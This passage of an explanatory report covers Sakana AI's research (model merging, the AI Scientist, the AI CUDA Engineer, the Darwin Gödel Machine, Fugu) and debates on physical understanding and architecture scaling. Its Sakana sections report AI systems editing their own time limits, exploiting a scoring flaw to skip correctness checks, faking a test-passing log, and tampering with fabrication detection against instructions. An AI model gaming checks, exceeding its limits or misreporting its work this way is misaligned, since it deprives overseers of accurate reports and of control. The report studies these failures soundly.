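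The second method changes the route that text takes through the layers without changing the parameters. A layer of one model can feed into a layer of another. Two models of 32 layers each, with a free choice of layer at each of 60 steps, allow about 10^109 routes. To reduce that number, the researchers laid out all 64 layers in order, repeated the list three times and gave each of the 192 places an on-off switch. About 6 × 10^57 routes remain, which is still far too many to try individually but few enough for evolution to find good ones. A layer in a new position receives inputs unlike those it was trained on, so the search also finds a multiplier for each jump between layers. Without the multipliers, performance fell by more than 20%.

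The two methods also work together. The researchers first mixed the parameters of all three parents, then routed text between the resulting model and the Japanese parent.

### The Japanese mathematics result

The final test used 250 problems that played no part in the search.

| Model | Parameters | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese parent | 7 billion | 9.6% |
| First mathematics parent | 7 billion | 18.4% |
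| Second mathematics parent | 7 billion | 30.0% |
| Parents mixed without a search | 7 billion | 35.2% |
| Best parent after fine-tuning | 7 billion | 43.2% |
| Parents mixed by evolution | 7 billion | 52.0% |
| Layers rerouted by evolution | 10 billion | 36.4% |
| Both methods | 10 billion | 55.2% |
| GPT-4 | undisclosed | 78.8% |

The search accounts for much of the gain, since the same parents scored only 35.2% when mixed with standard settings. Fine-tuning a parent on the 1,069 problems helped less than merging and often damaged its general Japanese. The combined method solved eight more problems than mixing alone, a difference that could be due to chance.

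The parent models scored low partly because the marking rule required both correct mathematics and Japanese. The merged model mostly combined skills that separate models already had, although it also solved some problems that all three parents had failed to solve. The result is striking for so little computation, but GPT-4 still scored far higher.

Merging also requires access to the models' parameters, and mixing those parameters usually requires models with a common ancestor. OpenAI and Anthropic do not release the parameters of their best models, so nobody else can merge them. Evolution may not be the best way to search for merging recipes. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) describes work in which Bayesian optimisation found competitive recipes in far fewer trials when it only had to set mixing weights.

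### The AI Scientist

In August 2024 Sakana AI and academic partners released the AI Scientist, a program that uses a language model to do machine-learning research. It proposes ideas, searches the literature to see whether they are new, and edits code to test them. It then runs the experiments, plots the results, writes a paper and reviews it. Sakana AI put the cost at about $15 a paper.

The team submitted three papers written by a second version of the system to a workshop at ICLR 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. One, which reported a negative result, received an average score of 6.33, above the workshop's threshold for acceptance. The team withdrew it, as planned. Vector Institute's *The AI Scientist* (2026) calls it the first paper written entirely by AI to pass formal peer review. However, workshops are easier to get into than the main conference, and none of the three papers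 met the main conference's standard.

In March 2026, *Nature* published an account of the whole project, *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*. In it, Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026) warn that such systems could overload peer reviewers and add noise to the scientific literature. The journal's reviewers assessed this paper about the system, which does not mean they endorsed the papers the system writes.

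An independent test of the first version was much less favorable. In *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025) asked the system to find ways to reduce recommendation software's energy use. They had to supply a working experiment in a special format and two starting ideas, so the research was not fully automatic. The system added ten ideas of its own.

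| Stage | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Checking novelty | It called all 12 ideas new, including several well-known techniques |
| Running experiments | 5 of 12 failed because of coding errors |
| Reporting results | 4 of 7 papers contained wrong or invented numbers |
| Citing other work | Papers had a median of 5 references, and only 5 of all 34 dated from 2020 or later |
| Reviewing | It rejected all 7 of its own papers, and 9 of 10 papers by people, 4 of which human reviewers had accepted |

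Some experiments that ran were also flawed. One was supposed to compare four values of a setting but used the same value throughout. In another, the system claimed to have saved energy because training took 115 seconds instead of 116, although memory use had gone up. Its automated reviewer missed the most serious errors.

Beel and colleagues still considered the system a significant step. The seven papers cost $6 each and took about three and a half hours of human work. The researchers compared the papers' quality to that of work by an unmotivated undergraduate rushing to meet a deadline. Their test covered one small dataset and used a language model from May 2024, so the failure rates are a poor guide to later versions. They do suggest that a paper can look complete and tidy even when its experiment did not work.

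When an experiment ran too long, the first version of the AI Scientist also tried to extend the time limit its developers had set, instead of making the experiment faster. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a collection of surprising behaviour by AI systems, shows changes the system made to its own run scripts. This caused no harm, but the limit was weak because it was in code the system could edit.

### The AI CUDA Engineer

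On 20 February 2025, *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) presented a system that writes CUDA kernels, small programs that carry out operations such as matrix multiplication on Nvidia chips. Language models wrote the kernels, and an evolutionary search kept the fastest and built on them. Sakana AI claimed the kernels ran 10 to 100 times faster than ordinary code in PyTorch, the standard software for training neural networks.

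Within days, outsiders ran the kernels and got very different results. One found that a kernel made the work three times slower, according to Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims that its AI can dramatically speed up model*. Lucas Beyer, then at OpenAI, traced the discrepancy to a subtle bug in the code. The search had exploited a memory flaw in the scoring program that in a number of cases let a kernel avoid the correctness check, as Import AI (2025) explained, so the system received high scores for work it had not done.

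Sakana AI acknowledged the flaw, said the system could also have found other exploits in the benchmark, and apologised. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* reproduces the statement, in which the company promised to revise the paper and said it had already closed many of the loopholes.

Simple arithmetic can catch many such errors before publication. Multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices takes about 1.4 × 10^11 FLOP, so a chip that performs 10^15 FLOP per second needs at least 0.14 milliseconds. If the ordinary code takes 0.2 milliseconds, a kernel that does the multiplication can be at most about 1.5 times as fast. A measured speed-up of 100 times would mean that the measurement was wrong or that the kernel had skipped the work.

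Sakana AI tried to repair the problem that September with *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (2025), which showed that the public benchmark KernelBench accepted "cheating" kernels with fake speed-ups of 50 to 120 times, and introduced stricter tests. KernelBench's makers later tightened their own tests too. Their *KernelBench v0.1*, from the Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab, lists common ways in which models had gamed the benchmark and advises users to check whether a claimed speed-up is plausible. The fault was therefore not unique to Sakana AI, but the company should have been suspicious of the numbers it published.

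### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Jürgen Schmidhuber, Ha's co-author on the 2018 world-model paper, once proposed the Gödel machine, a program that would rewrite itself only after proving that the change was an improvement. Such proofs are almost never possible in practice, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) replaced the proof with a test.

Their system starts with one coding agent, a language model with simple tools for running commands and editing files. It then repeats a cycle:

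1. Choose a parent from an archive of agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring.
2. Have the parent study records of its own failures, propose a new feature and add it to its own code.
3. Test the offspring on programming tasks.
4. Add it to the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

Keeping weaker agents lets the search recover from dead ends. The best agent's ancestors included two that had scored worse than their parents.

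Over 80 cycles, the share of tasks solved on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software, rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. A separate run raised the score on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents gave themselves more precise editing tools and learned to make several attempts and pick the best. Scores improved less in versions of the experiment without self-modification or without the archive.

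The SWE-bench figure is probably somewhat inflated, because the researchers used the same tasks to choose the best agent and to report its score. But the improvements carried over to tests not used to choose it. The agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about double the starting agent's score. With a newer language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the evolved agent solved 59.5% of SWE-bench tasks, compared with 19.0% for the original agent.

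The system improved the software around the language model but not the model itself, and it could not change the procedure that chose parents, so it is a limited form of recursive self-improvement. One SWE-bench run took about two weeks and considerable spending on another company's model. Other researchers have built on the system. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, that judges an agent partly by how well its descendants perform.

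An agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine also faked evidence. Sakana AI disclosed at the system's launch that the agent had produced a log falsely showing that it had run software tests and passed them. The researchers then set the system the task of reducing such fabrications. One version scored highly by interfering with the means of detecting them, against explicit instructions, which the researchers discovered by examining its code. They had kept every agent in an isolated environment and recorded each change. Their paper reports no evidence of malicious behaviour, but a system can exploit a flawed score without malice, and Zhang and colleagues warn that repeated self-modification could make such flaws worse.

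### Fugu and the checking of later claims

Sakana AI's main product, Fugu, uses a group of models that only their makers can merge. The company's *Sakana Fugu Technical Report* (2026) describes two versions, both released in June. The basic version is a small language model that reads a request and passes it to whichever larger model seems best suited, such as Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. Fugu-Ultra writes a plan of up to five steps and specifies for each step a task, a model and which earlier answers that model may see.

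To train the basic version, the company ran every model in the pool several times on questions with known answers. If r_j is model j's average score on a question, the target probability of choosing it is

p_j = exp(r_j / τ) / Σ exp(r_k / τ),

where the sum runs over all the models and τ controls how strongly the best one dominates. With scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 and τ = 0.3, the probabilities are 67%, 24% and 9%. An evolutionary search then adjusted the choices on longer coding tasks. For Fugu-Ultra, the company used reinforcement learning, with a reward of 0 for an unreadable plan, 0.5 for a readable plan that led to a wrong answer and 1 for a correct answer.

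| Benchmark | Fugu-Ultra | Fugu | Best of the three larger models |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro (fixing software) | 73.7 | 59.0 | 69.2 (Opus 4.8) |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 82.1 | 80.2 | 78.2 (GPT-5.5) |
| GPQA Diamond (advanced science) | 95.5 | 95.5 | 94.3 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 50.0 | 47.2 | 49.8 (Opus 4.8) |
| MRCRv2 (recall from long texts) | 93.6 | 86.6 | 94.8 (GPT-5.5) |

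Fugu-Ultra beat all three on seven of eleven benchmarks, tied on one and lost on three. But most of the larger models' scores came from their makers, who may have run the tests differently. The basic version of Fugu scored 10 points below Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro, even though it could have used Opus 4.8 for every task. Either Fugu chose models poorly, or Opus scores lower under Sakana AI's test conditions than under Anthropic's. If the second explanation is right, Fugu-Ultra's real advantage over Opus may be larger than the table shows.

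A fair comparison would also give a single model as many attempts as Fugu-Ultra's plan has steps. The report does include one test under matched conditions, in which each system did three runs of 123 experiments to improve the training of a small language model. Fugu-Ultra reached an average loss of 0.9774 and the best single model 0.9781. Results varied between runs by more than that difference, so the two are effectively tied.

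Early users were less impressed than the benchmarks might suggest. The Decoder's *Sakana AI's Fugu orchestrates multiple LLMs to match Anthropic's Fable and Mythos* (2026) reported that Ethan Mollick, who studies the use of AI, found Fugu-Ultra "incredibly slow". His usual coding tests took 30 minutes, and the results fell short of Anthropic's Fable. Sakana AI later announced that version 1.1 had gained up to 7.9 points and overtaken Fable 5. The Decoder's *Sakana claims its AI model router Fugu Ultra v1.1 now beats Fable* noted that all the figures came from the company. Fugu Max and a second generation of Fugu-Ultra followed in September (Singh, *Beyond the Model*, 2026).

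Checking of Sakana AI's claims has improved unevenly since the AI CUDA Engineer. The stricter kernel tests were a direct response to the error. Outsiders judged some of the later research, including the *Nature* paper and ALE-Agent, which took first place against 804 human participants in a public programming contest. Fugu's published report makes its methods and test settings easier to examine, but customers still rely mainly on Sakana AI's own measurements.

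### New research groups and a model of its own

Sakana AI set up a Recursive Self-Improvement Lab in June 2026 to continue this work. In its launch announcement, the company said it wants a self-improving system that learns as much as possible from each attempt, rather than one that uses the most computation. It hopes this will let countries without enormous data centres build advanced AI. The company also admitted that its systems had made changes that passed benchmarks but failed in use, and had found shortcuts around their constraints. It now calls these failures the central engineering problem of self-improvement.

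Sakana announced its Frontier Intelligence Group on 18 September to explore alternatives to current neural networks. One of the group's projects, the Continuous Thought Machine, gives artificial neurons more of the timing and internal structure of biological ones. Another trains networks of up to 1,000 layers without backpropagation, the usual way of working out how to adjust each parameter. Schmidhuber joined the company as chief scientific adviser the same month.

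In October Sakana AI announced that it would also train language models from scratch, under the provisional name Sawara. The first, a small model, is due in spring 2027 if all goes well. *Sakana AI Begins Work on Sawara, Japan's Homegrown Foundation Model* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Ha told TechCrunch pretraining was "the only thing [left]" for Sakana AI to become a "full-stack company". He has factories and other industry in mind in the long run, and the small model is meant to run on customers' own computers. AI agents will help plan the training experiments, according to *Sakana AI Names Sakana Sawara as Its Model Pretraining Project* (EconoTimes, 2026).

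Until then, the company builds on other people's models. Sakana AI's *Sakana Namazu Small* (2026) introduced a 30-billion-parameter model in November, made by further training Nvidia's open Nemotron 3 Nano. Its average score across 25 benchmarks was higher than that of an Nvidia model four times its size. The gains were largest in web research and reading long documents, and small on questions answered from memory. This pattern suits Sakana AI's approach, since further training can teach a model to use information well more cheaply than it can add missing knowledge.

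Sawara is a partial retreat from the idea that a small lab can rely on combining existing models. Fugu works only as long as other companies sell access to their models, and Namazu only as long as somebody releases good open ones. Ha presents pretraining as one of three parts of Japan's independence in AI, alongside adapting open models and coordinating closed ones. That independence also matters commercially, because on 27 November Sakana AI founded a subsidiary for defence and intelligence work, which it intends to make a core business. Ha's belief in constraint could still prove right if Sawara outperforms other models trained with the same amount of computation. Merging and Fugu could not test that belief, because other companies had paid for most of the training.

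## Do language models lack an understanding of the physical world?

Language models now answer many everyday questions about physics correctly, but even the best are far worse than people at judging what is happening in a picture or video. Models trained on video have not clearly done better on the hardest tests. In a November 2026 interview, LeCun repeated his claim that training on text alone can never produce human-level intelligence, according to IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026).

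"Understanding" is easier to test as a set of abilities: predicting what will happen, noticing when something impossible has happened, and choosing actions that work. A system can have one of these without the others.

### The object on the moving table

In a January 2022 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, LeCun made the testable prediction that even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn that pushing a table also moves an object sitting on it. Everyone knows this, but he believed that no text explained it.

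LeCun was wrong about this example. By early 2023 ChatGPT could answer the question, and most of its training text predated the interview. Text rarely states the rule, but it often describes trays, carts and trains carrying things. Still, being able to say that a cup moves with a table is different from knowing how hard one can pull the table before the cup tips over. It is too early to judge LeCun's other forecast, that world models will dominate AI by about 2030.

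### A small model against one 660 times its size

*Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2026), the October 2026 study that Cadot reported, tested how closely a text model's latent representations match those of an image model. This is narrower than measuring how well a model represents the world. Balestriero and LeCun both list AMI Labs as an affiliation, which the main earlier JEPA papers did not.

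The test uses 1,024 images with captions. An image encoder called DINOv2 gives each image a latent representation, and the program finds the ten other images with the closest representations. It does the same for the captions, using the text model. The score is the average share of the ten neighbours that the two lists have in common. Unrelated lists would score about 0.01 by chance.

| Text model | Parameters | Score |
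|---|---|---|
| JEPA trained on different descriptions of the same image | 109 million | 0.184 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 72 billion | 0.154 |
| Llama-3-70B | 70 billion | 0.151 |
| Next-token model, same texts as the JEPA | 109 million | 0.111 |
| JEPA trained on damaged copies of a single text | 109 million | 0.088 |

On average, the winning JEPA shares 1.8 out of ten neighbours with the image model, and Qwen shares 1.5. During training, the JEPA learned to represent different descriptions of the same image similarly, which favours keeping what the descriptions share and dropping their wording.

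The comparison between the three small models is reasonably fair because they share an encoder and learned from the same texts, although the researchers tuned the settings only for the winning JEPA. The comparison with Qwen is much less fair. Two of the three texts for each image came from a captioning program that could see the image. When the researchers replaced these in a smaller experiment with paraphrases written without the image, the score fell from 0.107 to 0.060. Balestriero and LeCun acknowledge that their model's lead over the large language models depends on the captions. Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 also date from 2024, and their developers built them to write text, not to match an image encoder.

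Nothing in the test moves, falls or breaks, so it barely tests understanding of physics. The top-scoring model was also trained only on text. If the score did measure understanding of the world, the study would be evidence that a model can learn much of it from text, given a better training target than predicting the next token.

The paper also contains a theorem that JEPAs trained separately on text and images learn the same representation, up to a rotation. The theorem assumes that each observation fully determines the state of the world, and that the training problem has only one solution, up to a rotation. Xin Li (2026), in *Same-State Pairs Make One JEPA Proof of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis Vacuous*, objects that a caption describes only part of a scene, so the theorem does not apply to the experiments. If both members of every training pair showed the same state, many unrelated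 representations would usually achieve a perfect loss, and the second assumption would fail. Li accepts the experiments as evidence that some training pairs are better than others. Balestriero and LeCun say that no experiment meets the theorem's conditions exactly, and that their analysis leaves out JEPAs that predict the effects of actions, the kind AMI wants for its world models.

### Noticing the impossible

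Psychologists study what babies know about objects by showing them possible and impossible events and measuring how long they look. AI researchers run a similar test with pairs of videos, such as one where a ball rolls behind a screen and comes out again and one where it never reappears. A model that predicts video should make a larger error on the impossible version, and researchers call this error "surprise". They test language models with written questions instead.

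*Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (Garrido, Ballas and colleagues, 2025) reports that V-JEPA, the predecessor of V-JEPA 2, picked the physically impossible video 98% of the time on the IntPhys test, 66% on GRASP and 62% on InfLevel. A pixel-predicting model, an open language model and Gemini 1.5 Pro did little better than untrained networks. LeCun co-wrote the study, which is probably the best experimental support for his position.

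The advantage nearly disappeared on a harder test that some of the same researchers published four months later. *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) uses realistic scenes, moving cameras and objects that stay hidden for longer. Each scene has four videos, and an outcome that is possible in one pair is impossible in the other, so a model cannot pass by learning that certain movements look odd. Random guessing would score 50% on average.

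| Model | What it predicts | IntPhys | IntPhys 2, held-out scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | Latent representations | 98.3% | 54.7% |
| V-JEPA 2 | Latent representations | 87.2% | 56.4% |
| Cosmos | Compressed video | 85.4% | 48.8% |
| VideoMAEv2 | Pixels | 59.4% | 53.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Text | 56.4% | 56.1% |
| People | | not listed | 92.4% |

V-JEPA 2 and Gemini score about the same on the new scenes, and both are close to chance. The older scores may also overstate V-JEPA's ability, because Garrido and colleagues chose the length of video context that gave the best result for each model and property. *Time-JEPA* (2026) used one fixed setting and measured only 50.7% for the original V-JEPA on GRASP, though the two studies may have used models of different sizes.

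### What a video model's surprise measures

A large prediction error can mean that an event is impossible or just hard to predict. *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims* (Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev, 2026) separates the two possibilities with a simulated falling ball. The ball drops towards either a solid platform or a gap, then either stops at the platform's height or keeps falling. Stopping is normal on the platform but impossible over the gap.

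V-JEPA 2 made a larger average error when the ball stopped, whether or not anything was there to stop it. Its average error was therefore smaller when a ball passed through a solid platform than when one landed on it. When the researchers set a single error threshold for "impossible", it wrongly flagged about 69% of the possible videos.

The surprise may also come from the wrong part of the picture. *Probing Where Surprise Happens* (Xu and Cai, 2026) compares the error over the whole frame with the error where the violation occurs. For a small V-JEPA early in its training, the two measures gave different results on 28.7% of pairs. By the end of training, that share had fallen to about 11%.

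A model can hold physical information that its prediction error doesn't reveal. Researchers look for this information by training a probe, a small classifier that uses the model's latent representations to predict whether a video is physically possible. Hristov and colleagues used a simple probe on IntPhys 2 and got 57.9% accuracy from V-JEPA 2 and 49.2% from a model trained to predict pixels. *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026) used a stronger probe that can compare moments in time and got 78.4% from V-JEPA 2 and 76.5% from VideoMAE, another pixel model. Those percentages are consistent with a test of 51 items, which would make the gap a single item. Part of the accuracy also comes from the probe itself, which learns from labelled examples. *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (2026) found that the middle layers of V-JEPA 2 were more useful for detecting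 physical violations than the last ones, which may help explain why its final predictions don't reliably show what it has learned.

These results weaken the case for latent prediction, but they don't strengthen the case for language models. They also bear on LeCun's comparison between text and what a child sees. Xu and Cai recount that a V-JEPA trained on head-camera recordings from three young children did poorly on IntPhys 2. The recordings last about 472 hours, 3% of the waking time LeCun counts for a four-year-old, so this is far from a full test. But children also push, drop and throw things, and *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025) raises the possibility that no amount of watching is enough.

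### How current language models do

Most leading language models now accept images, and many accept video. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu et al., 2026) tested 25 of them on 522 questions that people can answer almost at a glance, such as whether a car would fit between two parked ones.

| | All questions | Physical and spatial | Time and causes | Social |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 93.1% | 94.9% | 97.0% | 89.1% |
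| GPT-6 Astra | 53.6% | 53.6% | 58.2% | 46.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 46.6% | 45.8% | 55.2% | 36.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 44.6% | 44.9% | 44.0% | 34.8% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 31.2% | 28.6% | 38.1% | 22.4% |

This is a large gap for models that can solve research problems in mathematics. Longer reasoning and image-editing tools helped modestly. Guo and colleagues attribute 53% of the failures to misreading what is visible, 41% to wrong inferences about what is hidden, and only 5% to faulty logic. That fits LeCun's view that these systems handle symbols better than they handle the physical world. However, 21 of the 25 models did worst on social questions, so the weakness is not specific to physics.

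Other tests find similar gaps. *PhysCount* (2026) asks models to count physical objects rather than appearances, so a cup and its reflection count as one. People scored 97.1 out of 100, while Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 36.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored 20.8. *QuantiPhy* (Li, Xiang and colleagues, 2026), co-authored by Fei-Fei Li, asks more than 3,300 questions about videos, each with a numerical answer. It found that models relied more on remembered facts than on the video.

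None of these tests shows that a world model would do better. A JEPA cannot answer questions in words, and video generators can also struggle to predict what happens next. *Foresight at the Event Boundary* (2026) gave six video generators the start of an event. Some often failed to produce the consequence, and others produced it much too late, although people could often anticipate it from a single frame.

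### Maps and orbits inside sequence models

A model can predict well without learning the process behind what it predicts. In 2024 Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for New York taxi rides. The models almost always proposed legal turns, but the street map implied by their routes contained many streets that do not exist. When the researchers closed 1% of the streets, so that some trips required detours, the share of valid routes from one model fell from nearly 100% to 67%.

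The group tried the same idea on physics in 2025. A transformer trained on simulated orbits accurately predicted the paths of planets. But when the researchers trained it further to output the force on each planet, its outputs implied a law of gravity that looked nothing like Newton's and changed depending on which solar systems were sampled.

A 2026 reply by Ziming Liu and colleagues, *From Kepler to Newton*, traced much of this failure to how the model was set up. They had the transformer predict positions as continuous numbers instead of tokens and added noise to its input during training. It then learned the orbits' ellipses. When they also limited its attention to the most recent moments, it learned to represent forces. Transformers can therefore learn such laws, but a model that predicts accurately has not necessarily learned them. All these networks were small and trained on one narrow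 kind of data, so they are weak evidence about a model also trained on physics textbooks.

### Robots

Acting in the physical world is the most direct test of understanding it, and developers already adapt language models to do this. They start with a model trained on text and images, then train it further on recordings of robots to produce a vision-language-action model, which outputs movements. One such model, π0.5, did about as well as LeWAM in LeWAM's small real-robot trial.

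The evidence from video models is stronger. In February 2026, Nvidia researchers introduced DreamZero, which is built on a video generator and learns to predict upcoming frames and a robot's actions together. They reported that it did more than twice as well as leading vision-language-action models on new tasks and in new surroundings. This suggests that models learn more about movement from video than from captions. But DreamZero generates visible video, so the result supports advocates of generative models at least as much as it supports LeCun. It also comes from Nvidia's test of its own system, so it is not conclusive.

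### A narrow claim and a broad one

LeCun makes two claims. The narrow one is that models learn physical skills poorly from text alone. The evidence mostly supports this, even though his table example failed. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) calls language models implicit world models, which pick up regularities from descriptions of events, but points out that their training has no explicit notion of action. A fair experiment would train two networks of the same size with the same amount of computation, one on text and the other on video, and then give both the same few hours of robot practice. If the text-trained network learned unfamiliar movements just as quickly, the narrow claim would be wrong.

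The broad claim that language models are a dead end does not follow from the narrow one, because developers can add video and robot data to the same network. The broad claim would be seriously weakened if such a model matched people on the held-out scenes of IntPhys 2, for which Meta FAIR's *Leaderboard* tracks new results, and could also control unfamiliar robots without a separate world model. It would gain support if several generations of language models stopped improving on these tasks while a world model trained with similar computation overtook them. Language models have not stopped improving so far, and OpenAI's Sol models went from 28.6% to 45.8% on the physical and spatial questions in *Humanity's Sixth Sense* in a single update. Motamed (2026) says "the jury is still out" on whether more scaling without interaction will eventually be enough.

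## Do the alternatives keep their advantage at scale?

A startup with a better design still has to show that the design stays better when it and its competitors all use much more computation. So far, hybrid models have kept a modest advantage over transformers in a large controlled comparison. Diffusion language models need several times as much training compute as autoregressive ones to reach the same loss, at least when text is plentiful. Large developers have also taken up both designs, so a startup can be right about a design and still not profit from it.

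### What a fair comparison requires

Comparing two finished models reveals little about their designs, because the models usually also differ in size, data and training. A fair test trains both designs on the same text with the same compute. Researchers choose a compute budget, such as 10^20 FLOP, and train each design at several sizes, giving larger models fewer tokens so that every run uses the same compute. The best size gives the lowest loss that the design can reach on that budget. Repeating this at other budgets gives a curve of lowest loss against compute. *Hybrid Architectures for Language Models* (2025), for example, uses four sizes from 100 million to 3 billion parameters and five budgets.

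The slope of the curve can matter more than who leads at the start. Suppose an established design and a new one have the losses

established = 4.0 × c^−0.06

new = 3.8 × c^−0.05

where c is training compute in units of 10^18 FLOP.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Established design | New design |
|---|---|---|
| 10^18 | 4.00 | 3.80 |
| 10^20 | 3.03 | 3.02 |
| 10^22 | 2.30 | 2.40 |
| 10^24 | 1.75 | 1.90 |

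At 10^18 FLOP, the established design would need 2.4 times the compute to match the new one. The curves cross at about 1.7 × 10^20 FLOP, and at 10^24 FLOP the new design would need 5.7 times the compute to match the established one. A startup that stopped testing at 10^20 FLOP would think its design was ahead. If both designs had the same scaling exponent, the new one's lead would stay a fixed multiple of compute.

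Researchers can't measure how well JEPAs scale by plotting training loss against compute, because each JEPA produces its own targets. They would have to plot something like success on robot tasks instead, and success rates are noisier than losses. The clearest scaling evidence therefore concerns the ideas behind Liquid AI and Inception.

### Hybrid models against transformers

*Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026), from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI, compares a transformer, a purely recurrent network and a hybrid that keeps attention in one of every four layers. Each design was trained at seven sizes, up to about 1 billion parameters. The recurrent layers carry a fixed-size summary forward, as state-space layers do.

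When they fitted Chinchilla's formula to each design, the exponents were statistically indistinguishable. With both exponents fixed at 0.22, the constant B, which governs how much text a model needs, was 83.7 for the hybrid and 94.9 for the transformer. To get the same data term in the formula, the transformer needs

(94.9 / 83.7)^(1/0.22) ≈ 1.8

times as many tokens. The researchers project that the saving grows from 1.3 times at 1 billion parameters to 1.9 times at 70 billion, but this is quite uncertain. At 10^22 FLOP they predict a loss of 2.267 for the hybrid and 2.308 for the transformer, and the 95% interval for the difference runs from a hybrid lead of 0.14 to a transformer lead of 0.06.

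Their full-size training run is better evidence. They trained a 7-billion-parameter hybrid on about 6 trillion tokens, using a little over 40% of Chinchilla's compute, and compared it with Olmo 3, the institute's earlier transformer of about the same size. The hybrid reached the same loss on web text with 35% fewer tokens. With 64,000 tokens of context, it scored 76.9 on the recall test RULER, against 70.9 for Olmo 3 with the same context-extension method. But three-quarters of Olmo 3's layers attended only to a window of recent text, so the comparison did not test the hybrid against a model with full attention in every layer.

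The purely recurrent network had the lowest estimated loss at small sizes, but the hybrid did better at medium and large ones. A company that had tested only small models might have dropped attention altogether.

*Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (Qiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found less of an advantage. It compared full attention with six hybrids in models of up to 477 million parameters. On ordinary text, all seven performed nearly the same. On long documents, the hybrids differed considerably early in training and then converged. The researchers also restricted one type of layer at a time to about 2,000 tokens of context. Restricting the full-attention layers made predictions on long documents much worse, while restricting the efficient-attention layers made little difference.

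The two studies may disagree because Merrill and colleagues trained larger models, replaced more of the attention and used a more expressive recurrent layer. Neither scaling comparison included Liquid AI's short convolutions. But the results of Qiao and colleagues are a problem for any company that hopes to profit from a better low-compute layer, since the choice of layer mattered less the longer they trained the models.

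### Diffusion against autoregressive training

Inception concluded from Mercury 3 that autoregressive scaling laws also hold for diffusion. Controlled studies support this for the slope of the scaling curve, but they also find that diffusion starts much further behind.

*Scaling Beyond Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Sahoo, Lemercier and colleagues, 2026) compared three kinds of diffusion with autoregressive training on budgets of up to 10^20 FLOP. Masked diffusion needed about 14 times as much compute as autoregressive training to reach the same loss. A version that starts from random tokens needed 23 times as much, and one that can reuse stored keys and values needed 32 times as much. The researchers then trained all four designs at 1.7 billion parameters on 2.1 trillion tokens. The autoregressive model scored highest on all six multiple-choice benchmarks, but after fine-tuning, the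 random-token model scored 65.8% on school mathematics, against 62.9% for the autoregressive model. Every model wrote one token at a time in that test, so the random-token model didn't have diffusion's usual speed advantage.

In October, *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) reported much smaller multiples for newer designs. The researchers trained about 1,700 models and compared the designs at 10^20 FLOP.

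| Masked diffusion design | Compute needed, relative to autoregressive |
|---|---|
| Whole text, scored by an upper bound on the loss | 17.8 |
| The same models, scored exactly | 12.8 |
| Blocks of 32 tokens | 9.6 |
| Blocks of 32, with separate layers for finished text and the current block | 7.8 |
| The same, with blocks of 8 | 4.6 |
| The same, with blocks of 4 | 3.0 |

The first improvement comes only from replacing the upper bound with an exact score. That score takes the tokens one at a time, in the order the model would reveal them, so it doesn't measure the clashes that occur when a model reveals several together.

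Using smaller blocks to cut the multiple to 3.0 also gives up much of the parallelism, since a block of one token would make the model autoregressive. Wang and colleagues found that, with blocks of 32, training works best when about 77% of the layers refine the current block. Those layers run in every round, so this split increases the computation needed for generation. Volodymyr Kuleshov, Inception's co-founder, jointly supervised the study and has an interest in a low multiple, but the paper lists the loss of every model, so others can refit the curves.

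The gap in loss seems to stay roughly constant as compute grows. The fitted exponents are 0.062 for autoregressive training and 0.066 for diffusion on whole texts. Extrapolated, the two curves would cross at around 10^37 FLOP, trillions of times Chinchilla's compute. At three times the largest compute used for the fit, the measured gap for blocks of 16 was 0.262, close to the predicted 0.257.

Some researchers expect more from other kinds of diffusion. *Scaling Behavior of Discrete Diffusion Language Models* (2025) suggests, based on models of up to 570 million parameters, that random-token diffusion could eventually scale better than autoregressive training. *Continuous Diffusion Scales Competitively with Discrete Diffusion for Language* (2026) reports that the loss of continuous diffusion falls about as fast with added compute as that of autoregressive models. Wang and colleagues cite a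 figure of 20 times as much compute for continuous diffusion to match autoregressive models, so it too would stay behind if the two losses really fall at the same rate.

Inception mainly sells speed, which the loss does not measure. When Sahoo and colleagues plotted text quality against speed, autoregressive models were best below 200 tokens per second and diffusion models above that. A developer pays for the extra training once and gains speed on every answer, so even eight times as much training could be worth paying for in a heavily used product. But the extra training makes matching the best models on quality more expensive.

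### When text is scarce

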